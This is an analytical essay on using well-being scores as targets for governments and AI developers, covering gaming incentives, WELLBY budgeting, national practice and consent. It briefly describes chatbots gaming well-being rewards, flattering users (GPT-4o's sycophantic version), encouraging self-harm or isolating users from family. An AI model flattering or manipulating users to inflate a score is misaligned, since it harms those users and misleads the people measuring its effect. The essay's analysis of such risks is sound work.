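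Results matter most for the people most at risk, who are also the people it is least acceptable to endanger in a trial. Williams and colleagues cite ethical problems as one reason for using simulated users. A sensible order is to start with simulations, move on to volunteers in stable circumstances, and include more vulnerable people only at low pressure and with professional support. Nobody should test the strongest version on someone in a crisis. If a simulation already shows the chatbot encouraging self-harm, the developer doesn't need a human trial.

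Some of the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it. If a volunteer's chatbot persuades him to cut off contact with his sister, she is harmed too. On a hospital ward, patients can't easily avoid staff working for an experimental bonus, so the hospital should exclude from the test any trick that could affect treatment.

### The costlier measure is also a proxy

Long interviews, friends' reports and sleep records are better measures of well-being than a weekly rating, but they are still imperfect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, where even real human labels can differ from what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Likewise, an interviewer can wrongly conclude that a volunteer's life is going well because he describes it confidently.

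Choosing the costlier measure also means deciding questions that no trial can answer. Anderson and colleagues point out that any objective for a chatbot involves choosing a time horizon and whose interests count. A chatbot that makes users content for two months but harms their families will pass an eight-week trial that interviews only users. Interviewing the families too or waiting a year might reverse the result, and somebody has to decide which version of the measure is right.

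Disagreement between the score and the more expensive measure is stronger evidence than agreement. If the two diverge, at least one of them has stopped tracking well-being, and the survey body knows what to investigate. But both may rise only because they share an error. This becomes more likely each time a developer uses the same interviews to decide which version to release, so part of the more expensive method should change from one trial to the next.

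## Decide how much power the score should have

A pressure trial shows how far an organisation can push up a score before well-being stops rising with it. How hard people push after the trial depends on what they gain from a higher score. Whoever commissions the survey therefore has to choose which decisions the score may influence, and how strongly.

### Five uses, from debate to sole target

| Use | Example | What a higher score brings |
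|---|---|---|
| Information for debate | A statistical office publishes average life satisfaction | Good headlines for the government |
| Evaluation of one policy or release | A ministry compares what a therapy programme achieves with what it costs | That programme survives |
| A minimum | A developer may not release a model that makes users lonelier | Nothing, except for those near the minimum |
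| One term among several | Patients' well-being counts for a fifth of a hospital's bonus | A modest gain for every point |
| Sole target | A developer trains a chatbot only on users' ratings | Everything the optimiser can gain |

The incentive to game the score grows as you go down this table, except that a minimum gives an incentive only to those close to it. If a region loses a grant when its average falls below 6.0, officials in a region at 5.9 will try hard to gain a tenth of a point, while officials in a region at 7.0 have no reason to.

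Suppose a hospital manager earns a bonus of w thousand pounds for each point on a 100-point score. Raising the score by g points through coaching and similar tricks costs the manager the equivalent of ½g² thousand pounds in effort, plus a fixed £2,000 for finding a trick and risking a scandal. A manager who games the score does best by choosing g = w, which brings a profit of ½w² − 2 thousand pounds.

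| Bonus per point | Best amount of gaming | Profit from gaming |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | None | Would lose £1,500 |
| £2,000 | None, or 2 points | £0 |
| £3,000 | 3 points | £2,500 |
| £4,000 | 4 points | £6,000 |

In this model, a small enough bonus prevents gaming completely, but above £2,000 the profit from gaming grows much faster than the bonus. Keeping the reward for a high score small gives little protection with an AI system in training, because the system has no reputation to lose and training can reinforce a trick that adds only slightly to the reward. For example, users' clicks were just one of several signals in the reward for OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

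Publishing a figure also creates some pressure, even if no budget depends on it. In the 1980s the British government based its headline unemployment figure on the number of people claiming benefits, so any rule that made benefits harder to claim also lowered official unemployment. Voters were watching the figure, which gave officials a reason to lower it even without bonuses. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, cite a finding that all but one of the changes to the count lowered it.

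### The case against a quantity to maximise

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer would keep well-being research roughly within the first two rows of the table. They don't object to measuring happiness, but in *Happiness and Public Choice* (2010) they reject maximising either happiness or GDP. They want the research to help citizens choose good institutions and to inform political argument.

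Frey and Stutzer base their position on a distinction between choosing rules and acting within them. Citizens first agree on rules, such as who can call a referendum or whether regions set their own taxes. Parties and officials then compete under those rules. People can agree on rules more easily because they don't yet know which side of a future dispute they will be on. In tax policy, Frey and Stutzer would study which ways of deciding on taxes make citizens more satisfied, and would let voters and their representatives set the tax rate.

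They also argue that people value having a say, whatever the result, and call this benefit procedural utility. In Swiss cantons where citizens have more power to propose laws and vote on them, people report higher life satisfaction. The association is stronger among citizens than among foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote. Cantons differ in other ways too, so an experiment in Indonesia is more convincing. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, describes how researchers randomly assigned 49 villages to choose development projects either by a vote of all villagers or through representatives. The two methods led to similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

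A government that maximised life satisfaction could hold more referendums, since the Swiss benefit shows up in survey answers. But it would have a reason to stop holding them once they no longer raised the score, and citizens who keep their vote only on that condition don't really have a right to it. Stutzer says maximisation reduces citizens to "metric stations" that supply readings while somebody else decides. He expects some to become apathetic or resentful, which would also make their answers less reliable.

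Some decisions also have to be made before satisfaction scores are added up, such as whether the scores should affect damages or taxes. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident. One is as satisfied with life as before within a year, and the other never is again. A court that awarded damages for lost satisfaction would give the first person less because he coped well, and every victim would have a reason to exaggerate. Similarly, a tax system designed to minimise unhappiness might tax materialists less, because they hate paying, and tax people who adapt easily more. Frey and Stutzer think citizens should make these decisions before anyone knows who will be injured or taxed.

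Happiness may not be people's highest goal. A single mother may care more about meeting her responsibilities than about how she feels, and people sometimes see discontent as the only way to overcome a social evil. A campaign against an injustice could lower life satisfaction for years and still be worth supporting.

One of Frey and Stutzer's objections has weakened. In 2010 they relied partly on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no rule short of dictatorship can combine people's rankings of outcomes while meeting a few reasonable conditions. A year later they accepted that happiness scores would overcome this problem if researchers could compare them between people, because they also show how strongly people feel. Someone would still have to choose between raising the average and helping the least happy.

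### What an opposition does

An opposition party can expose a rigged figure, and it can also argue that the government is pursuing the wrong goal. Stutzer worries that such arguments would come to seem unnecessary if policy meant ranking projects by their effect on an index. A party that wanted to raise a neglected problem would then have to dispute the calculation.

Frey therefore wants several happiness indices to compete. Trade unions and environmental groups could publish their own, and each would have to explain what its index measures. He doesn't expect academics to do all the checking, because they could lose research funds or attractive posts if they criticise the government. But Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that happiness surveys are cheap, so a party can easily produce one that suits it, and voters may be left comparing numbers that nobody can reconcile.

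### The case for well-being as the goal of government

Governments already trade off health against policing and parks against roads. *A happy choice*, by Frijters and colleagues, argues that they should use a common measure to do so, because otherwise they rely on gut feeling. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) adds that a government with several objectives still needs one criterion to decide how much each matters.

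Frijters and colleagues propose the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, which extends the quality-adjusted life year from health to the whole of life. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Officials would rank projects by WELLBYs per pound and fund them in order until the money ran out. The last project to get funding sets the standard that any later proposal has to beat. With invented figures and a budget of £40 million, the ranking might look like this:

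| Project | WELLBYs | Cost | WELLBYs per £1 million | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy for depression | 9,000 | £10 million | 900 | Yes |
| Relationship coaching | 6,000 | £10 million | 600 | Yes |
| Parks | 8,000 | £20 million | 400 | Yes |
| Concert hall | 3,800 | £10 million | 380 | No |

Frijters and colleagues expect such a ranking to change priorities, especially in favour of mental health. In a large British survey, the factors they studied together explained only 19% of the variation in life satisfaction. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounted for 46% of that explained variation, and income for 10%. These are correlations, so they don't show how much a particular treatment would help.

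They admit that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that survey designers can easily manipulate the answers, but they don't propose a specific safeguard against either. Their general remedy is openness. The government would publish a list of the estimated effects of different policies and circumstances, cite the study behind each estimate, and replace an estimate when someone produced a better one. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings scientists together to agree on estimates for governments.

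An open list protects well against weak evidence, but officials who choose the studies still have a lot of power. The preliminary list includes an estimate that an extra year of compulsory schooling lowers life satisfaction by 0.03 points, with a high confidence rating for the UK. The estimate comes from a British reform of 1972, and Stutzer points out that an earlier study of the same reform found a positive effect. By choosing between the two studies, a ministry could make longer schooling look good or bad without changing any survey answers.

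Frijters and colleagues don't mention that the evaluations in their proposal are harder to game than the national average that Frey criticises. An evaluation compares people in a programme with similar people outside it, so a change in question order that raises everyone's answers cancels out. Tricks that affect only the people in the programme, such as coaching them before the survey, don't cancel out. There is also still an incentive to inflate estimates near the cut-off, since raising the concert hall's estimate by 6% would put it ahead of the parks.

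The two sides therefore disagree less about evaluating single policies than about how to use the results. Frijters and colleagues leave the size of the total budget to elected politicians, but in the long run they want the ranking to become the main way of dividing it up. Stutzer wants each result to hold up in political debate before anyone acts on it.

Evidence from elections gives some support to Frijters and colleagues, who report that well-being predicts votes for the governing party better than economic conditions do. If voters judge a government by how they themselves feel, it can't win them over by rigging the index. It then has a reason to improve their lives, although mainly in ways they will notice before the next election.

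### GDP and engagement are gamed too

Governments also game the alternatives to a well-being score, so the risk of gaming can't by itself settle how much power the score should have. Frey and Stutzer's examples include Greece and Italy, which used accounting tricks to qualify for the euro, and governments that varied how much of the shadow economy they counted in GDP. Frey thinks a happiness index would be easier to game, because someone who wants to distort GDP has to buy or sell things they otherwise wouldn't, whereas a false survey answer costs almost nothing. This is a good argument about citizens but a weaker one about governments, which can pressure the office that calculates either figure.

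Companies face the same choice when they consider replacing engagement as a target. A platform that rejects well-being surveys because people might game them will usually keep rewarding clicks and time spent, which publishers and political parties have already learned to exploit. The choice should depend on how much harm each target does under equal pressure, and a pressure trial could test both.

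### Practice in Britain, New Zealand and Bhutan

Britain mostly uses well-being data to evaluate individual policies. Its statistical office has asked people about their well-being since 2011, and in 2021 the Treasury published guidance on including well-being when comparing a project's costs and benefits. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, analysts can put a money value on effects on well-being where the evidence allows. The current main guidance, the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, helps officials advise on the best way to achieve an objective but leaves the choice of objective to others. In June 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the Treasury would update the 2021 guidance. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, replied that the February edition of the Green Book had reaffirmed the importance of considering well-being (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing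 Guidance*, 2026).

This is close to what Stutzer recommends, and far from making well-being the goal of government. Britain's What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which Frijters and colleagues counted on to collect and spread the evidence, closed in 2024. It had published Hey's *Summary of HM Treasury’s Green Book* (2021) when the guidance came out.

New Zealand gave well-being a more prominent role and later removed that role. Its 2019 budget, which Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line* calls the world's first well-being budget, set aside about NZ$26 billion over four years for aims such as better mental health and child well-being. The law later required governments to state well-being objectives in their budget plans and the Treasury to report on well-being every four years. The *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, in force since July 2026, ended these duties. The finance minister, Nicola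 Willis, said the Treasury should concentrate on economic and fiscal advice instead of "hazy feel-good ideas" (Inside Government, 2026).

Gaming doesn't seem to have been the main issue in the repeal. The think tank NZ Initiative supported it partly because of its view of what the Treasury is competent to do. *Public Finance Act Submission*, from the campaign group WEAll, opposed it and called for fiscal reports to cover the risks of not investing in things without a market price. An elected government was entitled to change course, but the repeal also removed a report that a future opposition could have used against any government. A reporting duty is therefore safer in a law that needs broad agreement to change.

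Bhutan comes closest to making happiness the official goal. Its constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for Gross National Happiness, and its index combines 33 indicators from nine areas, including health, education and the use of time. A 2022 reform abolished the commission that planned policy around this goal, but the goal remains in the constitution. Because the index is so broad, a minister can't raise it much with one survey trick, but the breadth also makes the choice of indicators and weights matter more.

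None of these countries lets a single survey score decide its budget, so their experience can't confirm or refute Frey's prediction that a sole target would lose its value.

### A company without an opposition

Frey and Stutzer rely on elections, rival parties and a free press to correct a government that pursues the wrong thing. An AI developer faces weaker versions of these checks.

| Check on a government | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer | Weakness |
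|---|---|---|
| Opposition parties | Outside researchers and rival companies | The developer controls most of the data |
| Elections | Users who switch to another product | Attached users stay, and other people affected have no vote |
| Constitutional rules | Regulation and published commitments | A company can often rewrite its own commitments |

The man whose chatbot turned him against his sister may never cancel his subscription. His sister has no say over the chatbot, whereas she could vote against a government policy that harmed her. Outside researchers are in the same position as Frey's academics, since a developer can refuse access to its critics.

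The case for limiting the score's power is therefore stronger for a developer than for a government. But Anderson and colleagues argue, in support of their opt-in well-being mode, that a developer has to train its model on something, while a government can treat happiness data purely as information.

A sensible compromise is to move down the table of uses one row at a time. A developer can first use well-being surveys to evaluate each release, then set minimums for serious harms. It should add well-being to the training reward only after a pressure trial, with a limited weight and a held-out measure in place. An outside body should approve each move, and the developer should agree in advance on what would reverse it. For example, if the held-out measure falls, the developer could return the weight to zero until someone finds out why. If well-being surveys were the sole target, nothing in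 the reward would discourage the model from gaming them.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose what each mode optimises for, and to publish summaries of how readily it agrees or disagrees with users and how this changes with each release. This would give critics some evidence, but it would work better if outsiders could also run their own surveys and tests, because otherwise the developer chooses which facts critics see.

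### Consent and privacy

Agreeing to answer a survey doesn't mean agreeing to let the answer train a chatbot, so the survey body should ask separately for permission to contact people again, to link their answers to their conversations or records, and to use the results in training. People must also be able to refuse without losing anything, and a patient who thinks a nurse will find out hasn't chosen freely.

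Volunteers can consent only for themselves, but training a model on their answers may change how it treats millions of others, including people whose idea of a good life is quite different. An opt-in mode limits this problem if the training affects only that mode.

Frijters and colleagues suggest that carers could rate the life satisfaction of people who can't answer for themselves, namely children under about 10 and people with severe Alzheimer's disease. In a care home, the carer may work for the organisation that gains from a high rating, so it would be safer to ask a relative and an independent observer as well.

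Well-being answers can also be used to influence the people who gave them. A companion chatbot with access to individual answers could flatter the users who reported loneliness, so keeping those answers from the optimiser protects both the users and the score. Anderson and colleagues call for minimal, privacy-preserving data collection, but they also want the well-being mode to detect signs such as lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance and growing dependence. Detecting these signs means tracking intimate details across many conversations. A developer could reduce this conflict by running the checks on the user's own device and keeping no central record.

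An average can reveal an individual's answer. If a ward reports an average of 6.0 for 11 patients, and then 6.4 after one of them withdraws, the total has fallen from 66 to 64. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that this patient answered 2. The survey body can prevent this by publishing results only for large groups and at fixed intervals.

### Paternalism

A government can also use a well-being score as an excuse to override what people want. Frey and Stutzer ask whether a government should ban alcohol if this would make the population happier in the long run. Knowing the score wouldn't settle that question, because it doesn't determine how far the state may intrude on private life.

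Research on smoking shows how well-being data can inform a policy decision without settling it. Stutzer describes an American study in which higher cigarette taxes were associated with greater happiness among likely smokers, and a European study in which higher taxes were associated with lower life satisfaction. The European study also found that smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied where a comprehensive smoking ban was in force. That is a reason to consider a ban, since it helps some people quit who already want to, but other smokers and non-smokers should also have a say.

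Anderson and colleagues want users to choose whether a chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would explain its objections by referring to the user's own goals, and the user could always overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. For example, a button marked "better for you" puts pressure on anyone who would prefer the other option. They want defaults and labels to be audited too.

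Letting users overrule the chatbot can defeat the purpose if they struggle with self-control. Someone who asks a companion app in the afternoon to stop at midnight may want to cancel the limit at one in the morning. Frey and Stutzer suggest letting people with weak willpower bind themselves in advance. The app could accept the cancellation but apply it only from the next day, provided the user had agreed to the delay and could still get help in an emergency.
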